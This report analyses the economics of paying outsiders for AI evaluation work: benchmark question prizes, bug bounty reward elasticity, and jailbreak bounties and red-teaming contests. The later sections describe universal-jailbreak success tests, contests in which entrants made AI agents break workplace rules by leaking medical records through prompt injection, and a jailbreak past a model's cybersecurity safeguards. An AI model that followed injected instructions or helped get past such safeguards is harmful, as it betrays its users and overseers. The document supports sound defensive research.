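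GPT-5.2's results on the repaired questions also offer some evidence that many of them passed the screen because their keys were wrong. The model answered 52.5% of them correctly after repair, compared with about 40% of the other text-only questions. If they had passed because they were especially difficult, it should have done worse on them. The comparison is imperfect, because the repair process drew on models' answers and may have favoured the models, and because the other questions include unsettled ones.

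The reviewers could have caught these errors, but their main job was to check whether a question suited the exam and was clear and difficult enough. Phan and colleagues told them that they did not have to verify a solution in full if it would take more than five minutes. That may be enough time to spot an ambiguous phrase, but not to rework a long proof or look up the evidence on a drug. Reviewers were therefore most likely to leave solutions unchecked for the difficult questions that the exam was meant to include.

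Among questions that failed Zhai and colleagues' first check, the answer key was wrong for 38.2% of those in biology and medicine and 36.8% of those in mathematics. Mathematicians seldom have to weigh conflicting studies, so a careful solver could probably have found most of the mathematics errors.

The filter and the thin review seem enough to explain most of the errors, and the incentive probably made matters worse by an unknown amount. The organisers' first audit found that questions from authors with low acceptance rates were more likely to be imprecise, which suggests that some people submitted many questions without much care. Replacing the prizes with a flat fee would not have solved the problem if the filter and the review had stayed the same. Paying one expert per question $86 to spend an hour solving it would have cost $215,000 for the 2,500 final questions, less than half of the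 prize pool.

### One large prize or many small ones

Economists study prize pools under the name of *contest theory*. In a simple model, n equally able people compete for a prize worth V, and each person's chance of winning is their share of the total effort. An entrant who spends x while the others together spend Y expects to gain

V·x / (x + Y) − x

The entrant does best where one more dollar of effort raises the expected prize by exactly a dollar, so V·Y / (x + Y)² = 1. If everyone makes the same choice, Y is (n − 1)·x, and each person's effort is

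x = V·(n − 1) / n²

| Entrants for a $5,000 prize | Effort by each entrant | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1,250 | $2,500 |
| 10 | $450 | $4,500 |
| 100 | $49.50 | $4,950 |

Increasing the number of entrants from 10 to 100 raises total effort by only 10%, so each person does about a ninth as much as before. In very large contests, the entrants' combined effort is worth nearly the whole prize. The result is similar with many prizes, so the model predicts that people attracted only by the money would put about $38 worth of effort into each question that reached reviewers.

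A benchmark question's validity depends partly on how carefully one person works out its answer key. Ten people who each spend ten minutes on separate questions do not produce the careful derivation that one person could in 100 minutes. A buyer who wants careful questions may do better to invite 20 specialists than to advertise to 20,000.

A large field of entrants is more useful when the buyer needs only one excellent result. In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (2011), Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani examined thousands of software contests and found that more rivals reduced the average entrant's effort but raised the chance that someone would find an exceptional solution. The second effect mattered most for problems where nobody knew in advance which approach would work. A large field is less useful for benchmark questions, because the buyer wants thousands of them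 and each has to be right.

The best way to divide the money depends on whether extra hours of work become more burdensome. *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2001) studies entrants who differ in ability and know only their own. If each extra hour is no more burdensome than the last, a single prize produces the most total effort. A second prize encourages entrants of middling ability, but it also gives the strongest entrants less to lose by missing first place. If each extra hour is more burdensome than the last, several prizes can be better.

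Several prizes suit question writers better than one because each extra hour of work is harder to give up. A chemist may happily give up one evening, but a tenth competes with work and family. Moldovanu and Sela's model also assumes that entrants don't mind risk, but many do. With a single $500,000 prize, each question that reached reviewers would have had a 1 in 13,000 chance of winning. Under the actual rules the chance was about 1 in 24, and equal payments for every public question would have made it about 1 in 5. The average payment per reviewed question is $38 in each case, but a cautious expert would much prefer the last arrangement.

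Equal payments have a disadvantage too, because they give writers no financial reason to improve a question that is already good enough to be accepted. A $5,000 prize gives them some reason, but how much depends on whether they know what the judges want. The contest's criteria were quality and novelty, so writers had to guess what would win. A buyer could instead require every winning question to pass an independent check for correctness.

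### Prizes for whole tasks and benchmarks

The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 was a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. In one winning task, the model had to end a well-known saying with an unexpected word, such as "heavy" after "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder", because they had memorised the saying better.

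The contest offered one prize of $100,000, up to five of $20,000 and up to ten of $5,000, for a maximum of $250,000. Entrants had to supply at least 300 test examples and could try them on public models. The organisers also ran the tasks on private models that entrants could not use, which made it harder to win with a trick aimed at one model. Entrants in the first of two rounds received feedback and could improve their tasks for the second.

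*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) describes a contest that received dozens of entries in each round but awarded no first or second prizes because no task met the standard for them. The 11 winning datasets each earned a third prize of $5,000, for a total of $55,000, or 22% of the advertised pool. Humanity's Last Exam instead promised a fixed number of prizes by rank, which commits the organiser to pay even if the entries are poor. A minimum standard protects the organiser, but experts who see most of a pool go unspent may value the next offer less.

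The effect the contest paid for was also less stable than it looked. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022), Wei and colleagues tested the 11 tasks on larger models. Performance still fell with size on only four, and on six it fell and then recovered. The tasks remained useful for studying how abilities change with size, but most did not give a buyer evidence of permanent weaknesses.

SafeBench, which CAIS ran in 2024 and 2025, gave prizes for complete safety benchmarks. It offered three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000, received nearly 100 entries, and awarded all eight prizes. Two of the top prizes went to Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, and AgentDojo, which tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the data they handle.

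The pool came to about $2,500 per entry, far less than it costs a research team to spend months on a benchmark, so most teams must have had other reasons to do the work, such as publishing a paper. Cybench and AgentDojo were both public in 2024, and American government testers were using them before CAIS announced the winners in 2025. Their later use is therefore weak evidence of the prize's effect, though it suggests that the judges picked benchmarks people wanted. The prize may also have drawn attention to less familiar winners.

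A panel that judges a whole benchmark can consider coverage, which it cannot do when ranking questions one at a time, but it is left with hundreds of details it cannot check. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known flaws in web applications, won one of the $20,000 prizes. When Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist for agent benchmarks to it, the corrections reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33%. An organiser could pay part of each prize at the announcement and the rest after outsiders have had a few months to test the winner.

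## What software bug bounties show about reward size

Each of these contests ran with a single set of prizes, so nobody knows what a larger pool would have produced. Software companies have better evidence, because many pay outsiders, known as bug hunters, for reports of security flaws, and some have changed the reward and counted the reports that followed. A flaw might be that a library's website shows a reader's loans at an address ending in their card number, so anyone who types another number sees a stranger's loans. A company posts a table of rewards, checks each report and pays the first person to report a real flaw.

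*Supply elasticity* measures how strongly bug hunters respond to pay. It is the percentage change in reports divided by the percentage change in reward. If a company doubles its reward and receives 20% more reports, the elasticity is 0.2.

### Google's increase of July 2024

Google left the rewards in its main bounty programme almost unchanged from 2013 until July 2024, when it raised the top reward from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards for its least important products stayed the same. Wang and colleagues, who all have ties to Google Research, studied 957 distinct bugs that 487 hunters reported in 2023 and 2024. They left out 2025 because AI tools for finding bugs became popular that year, and rival companies raised their own rewards.

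If reports were already increasing before July 2024, comparing the monthly averages before and after that date could make the existing trend look like an effect of the reward. So the researchers also fitted one straight line to the earlier months and another to the later ones. A gap between the lines at July 2024 means reports jumped when the reward rose. A steeper second line means they began to grow faster, which is plausible because a bug can take months to find. As a check, the researchers also looked at two other Google programmes whose reward tables didn't change, which received 367 bugs.

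In the table, top-tier bugs are those in Google's most sensitive services, and severity describes what an attacker could do with a bug, so some bugs belong in both rows. The last column is the extra spending divided by the number of extra bugs.

| | Bugs per month, before and after | Average pay, before and after | Elasticity | Cost of each extra bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 35.4, 48.3 | $1,507, $4,175 | 0.21 | $11,500 |
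| High severity | 9.88, 15.33 | $2,292, $7,558 | 0.24 | $17,100 |
| Top tier | 0.33, 3.33 | $7,417, $16,626 | 7.24 | $17,600 |

The 95% interval for all bugs runs from 0.09 to 0.45. The interval for the top tier is much wider, from 2.20 to 32.44, because the estimate is based on only about 6 bugs in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after it. Percentages also exaggerate a rise from such a low starting point. The gap between the top tier and all bugs is still large with a ratio of logarithms, which treats rises and falls alike and gives 2.9 for the top tier and 0.3 for all bugs.

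The number of reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptionally good had an elasticity of 1.34 with respect to pay. An earlier version of the paper estimated 2.16, with an interval from 0.70 to 9.00, so the number of such reports may not have risen faster than pay. It rose steadily after July 2024 without an immediate jump, as expected if good work takes time. The number of top-tier bugs jumped and also grew faster. Neither test found a clear change in the number of high-severity bugs.

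Hunters may have responded more to tier than to severity because they can choose the tier in advance. A hunter can decide to search Google's sign-in service instead of a minor product, but cannot predict how serious the next bug will be. If the same holds for question writers, paying more for a neglected topic should have more effect than paying more for a grade of difficulty that they cannot predict.

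### What an extra bug costs

Before the increase, Google spent about $22,600 a month on high-severity bugs (9.88 bugs at an average of $2,292). Afterwards it spent about $115,900 (15.33 at $7,558). The extra $93,200 a month bought 5.45 more bugs, or one for every $17,100. At Mercor's average of $86 an hour, $17,100 would buy almost 200 hours of an expert's time.

More than half of the extra spending, about $52,000 a month, went on higher pay for bugs that hunters were already reporting at the old rate. In general,

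cost of each extra item = new pay + old pay / elasticity

Suppose a buyer of test questions raises the rate from $100 to $150. With an elasticity of 0.2, each extra question costs $150 + $100/0.2, or $650. The second term is the raise paid on the existing questions, spread over the extra ones. With an elasticity of 1.34, each extra question costs about $225. A buyer can avoid much of this expense by raising the rate only where supply responds or where questions are scarce.

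The formula also shows that a precise estimate of elasticity matters less when few bugs are coming in. For high-severity bugs, the earlier version of the paper gave an interval of 0.08 to 0.65, which puts the cost of an extra bug between about $11,000 and $36,000. For the top tier, even the very wide interval gives a cost of only about $17,000 to $20,000, because Google was receiving so few of these bugs that raising the reward cost it little.

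These costs are accurate only if the reward caused the whole increase. The number of bugs in the two comparison programmes rose by 11% over the same period. If the number of high-severity bugs would have risen by 11% anyway, each extra one the reward brought in cost about $20,700. Average pay in those programmes rose by 76%, although their reward tables did not change. Average pay depends partly on which bugs arrive, so it is an imperfect measure of the rewards hunters are offered.

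In October 2024, Google also launched a separate bounty programme for its cloud products, which had accounted for about 40% of the bugs. When Wang and colleagues excluded cloud bugs, the overall increase disappeared, but top-tier and exceptional reports still rose. The evidence for an effect is therefore stronger for the most valuable bugs than for the total number.

### Who responded

Hunters who had taken part before July 2024 found fewer bugs overall after the increase, because some hunters always leave, but they found more top-tier bugs and wrote more exceptional reports. The share of bugs that were in Google's ordinary products fell by about half. Rewards for bugs in those products had also risen, so hunters seem to have responded to the wider gap between tiers as well as to the higher pay.

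The number of newcomers per month hardly changed, but a small group of them found many bugs. Most newcomers never find one. A buyer who judges a pay rise by the number of applicants could therefore miss its main benefit. The buyer should instead compare how many valid items each newcomer produces in their first six months, as Wang and colleagues did.

Some of this gain probably came from drawing hunters away from other companies, since Google's large rivals did not raise their rewards in the same months. If several AI developers raised their rates together, each would probably gain less than Google did. The gain may also fade. Top-tier and exceptional reports in the programme tapered off later in 2025, perhaps because hunters had already found the bugs within reach.

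### Reward size on a public platform

Sridhar and Ng (2021, *Hacking for good*) estimated elasticity using more than 3,800 monthly records from HackerOne, a platform that runs bounty programmes for other organisations. The records cover August 2014 to January 2020. In their main model, doubling the average bounty adds about half a valid report a month. The median programme received four valid reports a month, so its elasticity is between 0.1 and 0.2. Ng worked for HackerOne, which benefits if small companies believe that modest rewards are enough, but the result is close to Google's figure for all bugs.

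Sridhar and Ng think their estimate is probably too low because they could not account for severity. HackerOne's programme managers told them that beginners care little about the amount because they want experience and a reputation, while the best hunters have other offers and respond more to pay. The Google results fit this account. A buyer who needs routine items can probably pay modestly, but a low average elasticity is a poor guide to the pay needed to attract a leading specialist.

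HackerOne also has private programmes, which hunters can join only by invitation. Public programmes attract 3.5 times as many hunters but roughly ten times as many invalid reports. The extra hunters are therefore much less likely to send something useful, and the company has to read all their reports.

### More people or more from each person

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne and found that hunters soon run out of bugs they can find in any one programme. For a hunter's k-th bug in a programme, total rewards grew in proportion to k^1.40, but the chance of getting that far fell in proportion to k^−1.85. The expected payoff is the product of the two, so it is proportional to k^−0.45 and falls by the tenth bug to about a third of its value at the first. Across all programmes together, the expected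 payoff rises slightly with each bug, so a hunter does better by switching between programmes.

The number of bugs found in a programme, by contrast, rose in proportion to the number of hunters to the power 1.10, so twice as many hunters went with about 2.14 times as many bugs. Maillart and colleagues favour the explanation that each person brings different skills and habits, finds the bugs those can reveal and then stalls. They advise programmes to put more effort into recruiting new people than into keeping those who have done well. This is good advice for coverage, but the 1.10 figure doesn't prove that recruits are the reason more bugs are found, because software with many flaws also attracts more hunters.

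Hunters who move on often go to new programmes. Discoveries fell to about 40% of their first-week rate by the tenth week after a programme launched. Each new programme on the platform was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month at each existing one. Sridhar and Ng, using more data and a method meant to separate cause from coincidence, found no statistically significant effect of new programmes on existing ones. They did find that programmes received fewer reports as they aged. A buyer should therefore expect a burst of submissions at the start and have reviewers ready for it.

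A larger crowd also produces more duplicate reports, and only the first report of each flaw earns money. In a summary for CEPR, a network of economists, Zrahia and colleagues describe what happened on the platform Bugcrowd when the pandemic gave many people spare time. About 36% of valid reports earned money in March to May 2019, compared with 16% in the same months of 2020. With a $1,000 reward, the expected payment per valid report therefore fell from about $360 to $160. To match the 2019 expected payment, a company would have had to offer about $2,250 in 2020.

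The number of programmes grew much less than the number of hunters, which left many newcomers searching the same software. Zrahia and colleagues calculate that if programmes had kept pace, the platform would have paid for more than twice as many distinct flaws. When experts are plentiful, a buyer can likewise open new topics or systems before adding more people to the old ones.

Hunters who choose their own targets may also crowd into some areas. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) examined 25,358 valid reports on Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser. In these reports, 1,297 outside hunters had reported flaws in finished releases, but only 198 had done so in development versions, where flaws can be fixed before most users are exposed. Outside hunters, internal teams and attackers also found different types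 of flaws. Outside hunters therefore add coverage, but a company may need to pay them more to find the types that attackers use.

### When reports became cheap to write

The figures from Google and HackerOne come from a time when a convincing report took hours to write. With AI, a person can now produce one in minutes. Someone who sends 200 reports, each with a 1% chance of earning $500, can expect to earn $1,000 on average, even if every report is a guess.

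The curl project maintains free software that many other programs use to transfer data. It opened its first full bounty programme in April 2019 and closed it on 31 January 2026 (curl, 2026). According to LWN, a news site about free software, lead developer Daniel Stenberg had by then tried several ways to reduce low-quality AI-generated reports. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them publicly helped, but not enough. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* reports that the project's closing notice described the bounty as giving people "too strong incentives" to invent problems.

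Reports to curl fell at first, though some were still junk. They then rose to about double the 2025 rate, although curl offered no money for them. curl's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) describes most of the new reports as very good and nearly all as written with AI. About 15% to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, slightly more than before the flood of reports, and many others identified ordinary bugs.

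The curl case doesn't establish that removing the reward drove away the cheats, because AI tools improved in the same months and maintainers of many other projects reported the same change. Wordfence, a security company, kept paying bounties for flaws in WordPress, a popular system for building websites. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that the share of submissions whose writers said they had used AI rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% the following spring. The curl case does show that valid reports can keep arriving without a reward, at least for well-known software that AI can search with little effort.

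Good reports also take work to handle. The curl team refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 to rest, and curl's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) calls the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had paid more than $1.5 million for flaws in shared software since 2012, stopped taking submissions in 2026. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, 80% of the fund's money had gone to finding flaws and 20% to fixing them, and HackerOne, which announced the pause, said the balance between the two had changed. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* notes that the statement didn't make clear whether the main problem was junk reports or too many good ones.

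Junk reports raise the cost of *triage*, which means sorting reports to find those that are real, new and worth paying for. If an expert on $86 an hour spends two hours on each report, finding a valid one costs about $1,150 when 15% are valid and $3,440 when 5% are. Better filters reduce that cost, but they don't help a buyer that has more valid reports than it can act on. That buyer should move money from finding flaws to fixing them.

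### Deposits, caps and other entry rules

Some platforms and companies have kept their bounties but made it harder to submit reports. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) collects the new submission rules, including those in the table.

| Rule | Example | Cost to a careful newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Cantina keeps the money if a report is spam and refunds it for an honest mistake | Needs money to stake, and has to trust the judge |
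| Cap | Immunefi allows newcomers one report every 24 hours until one earns a reward | Small, unless they find several flaws at once |
| Track-record gate | The Node.js project blocks people with no record on HackerOne | Cannot take part |
| Working demonstration | GitHub has required one for each bug since May 2026 | Extra hours of work before learning whether the report counts |

A deposit can deter guessing without costing careful people much. In one hypothetical scheme, the reward is $500 and hunters lose a $20 deposit when the judge marks a submission as spam. Someone whose guesses are right 1% of the time expects $5 in rewards per guess, but loses about $18 in deposits if the judge recognises 90% of the wrong ones as spam. A careful hunter with a 40% chance of being right expects $200 per submission, and loses an average of 60 cents in deposits if the judge mistakes 5% of their failures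 for spam. The rule depends on a judge who can tell a guess from an honest mistake. Even a small deposit can exclude people without ordinary banking, which matters to a buyer who wants attacks in many languages.

Requiring a working demonstration makes triage easier, but it can exclude real flaws. The security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, the secret codes that give access to a system. Reviewers closed some reports without a reward because they wanted proof that the keys worked, which GitGuardian could have obtained only by breaking in.

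Track-record gates are the least precise of these rules. They stop people who open a new account after a ban, but they also exclude first-time experts, even those who might contribute as much as the few very productive newcomers at Google. A cap lets first-time experts prove themselves with one good report.

### When entry rules hurt the payer

Oyama and colleagues also modeled whether such rules benefit the company that pays the rewards. Their model extends a 2024 model by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, in which hunters and criminals race to find the same severe bugs. Hunters join until the expected reward, minus the cost of searching, just covers the burden of the entry rules, so a heavier burden means fewer hunters. Criminals never submit reports, so the rules don't affect them directly, but they find more of the bugs first because they have fewer rivals.

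The company pays for damage from the bugs that criminals find first, for rewards and for triage. Oyama and colleagues assume that triage costs rise in proportion to the hunters' total effort, at a rate β. In their main example, tighter rules cut the number of expert hunters from about 26 to 9. Their results imply that the company's total cost changes by

1.18 − 5.58·β

The first term is the added damage minus the savings on rewards, and the second is the saving on triage. The rules reduce costs only if β is above about 0.21. This figure is in the model's own units, so a company cannot compare it with its cost per report. The break-even point falls to 0.12 if a successful attack does a third as much damage. It generally rises with the damage, so the companies with the most to lose are the least likely to benefit from strict rules.

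Statistics for individual hunters can hide the harm. In the example, less competition raises each remaining hunter's chance of being the first to find a bug from 1.7% to 2.3%. A platform that tracks success rates would see an improvement even though the hunters as a group find fewer bugs.

The results apply to a company that keeps its reward fixed. In the main example, a company that can change its reward doesn't gain from stricter rules, because paying less is a cheaper way to reduce the number of hunters. That argument is weaker when AI is driving the volume of reports, as curl found after it stopped paying altogether.

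The model's most serious omission is junk reports. It assumes that every report comes from an expert who is really searching, so it includes the harm of losing experts but not the benefit of stopping people who guess. This probably makes entry rules look worse than they are. The model also assumes that hunters and criminals look for the same bugs, but Atefi and colleagues' findings suggest that the overlap is only partial, so losing a hunter may do less damage than the model implies.

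Oyama and colleagues offer a test that a company can apply to its own records. The rules have helped if the savings on triage and rewards exceed the damage from one severe bug multiplied by the drop in valid severe reports. Suppose a rule saves $60,000 a year and valid severe reports fall by three. If criminals would do $15,000 of damage with each unreported bug, the company lost at most $45,000, so the rule saved money overall. If they would do $200,000 of damage with each, the test is inconclusive, because criminals might never have found those three bugs.

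### From bugs to test questions and jailbreaks

Google could safely offer more for its most valuable bugs because its engineers can usually reproduce a bug and see what it exposes before they pay. Jailbreak buyers can similarly rerun the prompt, but running a test question on a model doesn't confirm that its answer key is correct. Google's results therefore support large pay differences between grades only for buyers who check items independently.

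The evidence on crowds applies best to attacks on a single model, which has a limited number of weaknesses, so several people may find the same one. Two chemists asked for hard questions are less likely to write the same question, so duplicates should be less of a problem for question writers. But a chemist may run out of good ideas in their specialty, so asking a new chemist for five questions may be better than asking the same one for fifty.

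The low elasticities in bug bounty studies may not carry over to private test sets. Bug hunters accept modest rewards partly because a published discovery can help their careers. Experts whose questions must stay secret get no such benefit, so they may respond more to higher pay. None of the bug bounty studies here assigned rewards at random. A buyer could test the effect of pay by offering two rates to randomly chosen groups of experts and counting the valid items from each.

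The harm from strict entry rules also depends on the buyer. If a developer's rules discourage someone who would have reported a jailbreak, an attacker may find it first. Benchmarks don't carry that risk, so stricter rules are easier to justify, and the main danger is a gap in coverage. For example, a veterinary pharmacologist may have no record on any platform but be the only applicant who can write questions about drug doses for horses. Requiring a track record would exclude that person, while limiting new writers to one question until their first acceptance would not.

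## Bounties and contests for jailbreaks

Bounties for jailbreaks are much newer than bounties for software bugs. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company yet had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's replies. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, compared seven AI developers and found that only Anthropic had a bounty for universal jailbreaks. Google's and Meta's bounties did not cover jailbreaks, and DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had no bounties. That August, OpenAI opened applications for a bounty similar to Anthropic's.

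### The terms

OpenAI and Anthropic both use a fixed list of dangerous questions to decide whether a jailbreak is universal. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), a single prompt had to get answers to ten questions about biology and chemistry, starting from a new chat and without triggering the moderation system. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the list to five questions and limited the test to the desktop version of the coding tool Codex. In July 2026 OpenAI replaced these short campaigns with a standing programme for its leading models.

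Anthropic has used bounties to test safeguards before releasing them. It described one in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* (August 2024) and another in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). A later Anthropic bounty pays up to $35,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

| Programme | Reward for a universal jailbreak | Success test | Reward for partial success |
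|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2025 | $25,000 to the first | One prompt, ten questions | $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts; smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | $25,000 to the first | One prompt, five questions | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | $50,000 | A set biosafety challenge | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |
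| Anthropic, August 2024 | Up to $15,000 | Detailed answers to ten questions | Not specified |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Up to $25,000 | A verified attack that works across many topics | Not specified |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Up to $35,000 | Answers to a set of biological questions | Not specified |

All six programmes admit people only by application or invitation. Anthropic said that keeping its programmes invite-only let it give timely feedback on submissions. OpenAI's participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, which in 2025 covered the prompts, the model's replies, the findings and all communications. Secrecy makes sense when the replies may contain dangerous biological information, and it gives the company time to block an attack before others copy it. But it denies researchers public credit for their work.

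A shorter question list makes the same $25,000 more attractive to researchers, but gives the company less assurance that a winning prompt would work on other questions. If a prompt has an 80% chance of getting an answer to each question, independently of the others, it would pass a five-question test 33% of the time and a ten-question test 11% of the time. The real difference is probably smaller, because a prompt that works on one question is more likely to work on the next.

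The $10,000 prize in 2025 covered a weakness that a test of single prompts can miss. An attacker who wants ten answers may be willing to use ten prompts, so a safeguard can stop every universal jailbreak and still fail. OpenAI has since dropped this prize, so researchers with a set of narrower attacks can only hope for a discretionary award, and they cannot estimate its value when deciding whether to take part. If OpenAI instead promised $5,000 for a defined partial success, a researcher with a 10% chance of achieving it could expect to earn another $500 on average.

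A narrow jailbreak can also have large consequences. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way past some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards after its release on 9 June. After the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users until 1 July. At the end of June, nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, so a bounty limited to universal jailbreaks would have paid nothing for Amazon's finding. Anthropic considered the finding minor because less capable models could identify the same software flaws.

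### Paying by severity

A company could pay for narrower jailbreaks on a scale that rises with severity. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and invited researchers to submit such jailbreaks through HackerOne. It scores each one on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many different tasks does it work on?
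- How easily can someone turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find or obtain it?

The scores combine into a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets level 0, whatever its other scores.

Anthropic designed the scale to help companies and governments discuss risks, and using it to set pay would create some bad incentives. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero on how easily attackers can obtain it, so its finder could earn less than someone who found an equally powerful one in an afternoon. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score on that question, so a researcher could increase the reward by leaking it. A buyer can avoid both problems by leaving that question out when setting the reward.

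A jailbreak's severity can also change over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but would be level 0 today because every security scanner detects it. The terms should therefore compare the jailbreak with the tools available on a fixed date, preferably the day the researcher submits the report.

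### What a chance at $50,000 is worth

An expert with a 2% chance of winning $50,000 would earn $1,000 on average, which would pay for less than 12 hours of work at Mercor's average of $86 an hour. Rivals lower this expected reward if the company pays only the first person to succeed. If all searchers are equally skilled, each one's expected reward is then $50,000 times the chance that anybody succeeds, divided by the number of searchers. The table assumes that each searcher has a 2% chance of finding a jailbreak and that their chances are independent.

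| Searchers | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected reward for each | Hours of work it would cover at $86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | $1,000 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 18% | $915 | 10.6 |
| 50 | 64% | $636 | 7.4 |
| 200 | 98% | $246 | 2.9 |

The number of rivals can matter more to a researcher than the size of the reward. Doubling the reward doubles each researcher's expected winnings, but cutting the field from 200 researchers to 50 multiplies them by 2.6. The smaller field is worse for the company, because the chance that somebody finds the jailbreak falls from 98% to 64%. Companies could at least tell applicants how many people they have admitted, so that researchers can estimate their odds.

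Paying only the first winner limits the company's costs but gives everyone else a reason to stop searching once someone has won. A researcher who has found a different jailbreak has little financial reason to write it up. The company then fixes one weakness and may learn about the other only when an attacker uses it.

Paying every finder removes that problem but raises the expected cost with 50 searchers from about $31,800 to $50,000. Some of the extra money may go to people who found the same jailbreak. In its public bounty for software flaws, Anthropic avoids this by paying only for the first of any duplicate reports and paying one bounty for several flaws with the same underlying cause. Its engineers can often trace such flaws to a particular piece of code, but it may be impossible to tell whether two jailbreaks that look different exploit the same weakness in a model.

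A more practical test of whether a jailbreak is new is for the company to run it again after blocking the earlier ones and see if it still works. This rule is fair only if the company updates its safeguards quickly, because researchers would otherwise wait months to learn whether their finding counts. Anthropic took about two weeks to train a new safeguard against the method in Amazon's report, and the safeguard blocked that method more than 99% of the time.

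### Three open contests

In open contests, many people attack the same models at once. Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run several, with sponsors that include AI developers and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Entrants tried to make AI agents break their rules in simulated workplaces, for example by disclosing one patient's medical records to another. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long contest, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later three-week contest. In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public test of its safeguards against questions about chemical weapons. It published the results in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

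| | Gray Swan, 2025 | Gray Swan, reported in 2026 | Anthropic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 | $55,000 |
| Entrants | Almost 2,000 | 464 | 339 who passed at least one question |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 272,000 | More than 300,000 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 | 4 |
| Prize money per success | $2.77 | $4.63 | $13,750 |

The cost per success varies so much mainly because the tasks were different. An entrant in Gray Swan's contests could succeed by making one agent do one prohibited thing, while an entrant in Anthropic's test had to get detailed answers to all eight questions.

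The 2025 Gray Swan contest divided its prize money among leaderboards for the total number of successful attacks, for speed and for being the first to break a model. Rewarding both volume and first successes gives people a reason to attack models that nobody has broken yet and to keep attacking those they have already broken.

This contest covered the organisers' list of harms very well. The organisers tested 22 models in 44 scenarios, or 968 combinations. They later chose up to five good attacks from each combination for a benchmark. The 4,700 attacks they chose must have come from at least 940 combinations, or 97%. However, because the organisers wrote the list, the contest could not reveal harms they had not thought of.

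The methods were less varied than the number of successes suggests. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates before counting, then looked for near-copies in a selection of 2,679 successful attacks. The largest group contained 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one person, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Three other people each supplied all the attacks in another group.

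The success rate per attempt also stayed fairly steady throughout the contest. Some entrants reused methods that had already worked, so this rate doesn't show how often they found new weaknesses. To tell when a contest has stopped being useful, a buyer should count new methods each week instead of successes.

The red teamer who submitted the 63 near-copies would earn $6,300 at $100 per success, but only $100 at $100 per distinct method, the same as someone whose attack worked in one scenario. Neither amount reflects the value of the finding well. A buyer could instead pay $100 for a new method and $50 for each further scenario in which it works, which would total $1,100 in this case. The red teamer would then have a reason to show how widely the attack works, but would earn nothing extra for submitting three versions for the same scenario.

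### Strong targets and fair judging

A buyer can learn more from a successful attack on a strong model than from one on a weak model. Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to break in the later Gray Swan contest. Entrants succeeded on about 0.5% of attempts against it, and in only 13 of 37 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues tried 44 of the successful attacks on other models, where they worked between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus.

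Gray Swan made it harder for entrants to find the weak models by hiding the models' names and listing them in a different order for each entrant. Most of the models had between 130 and 160 attackers each, but the weakest still received 19,600 attempts, compared with 12,000 for Opus.

Contests of this size need automated judges, which make mistakes. In Anthropic's test, another model decided whether each reply contained enough harmful detail. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic later estimated that 0.26% of submissions would have had a different outcome if the judge had graded them again. Most people resubmitted, and Anthropic regraded the work of two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth.

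Even with an error rate as low as 0.26%, a single wrong decision could cost someone $20,000. The 2025 Gray Swan contest let entrants appeal to human experts at the British and American government institutes. A buyer can limit the cost of appeals by offering them only when a decision affects a prize.

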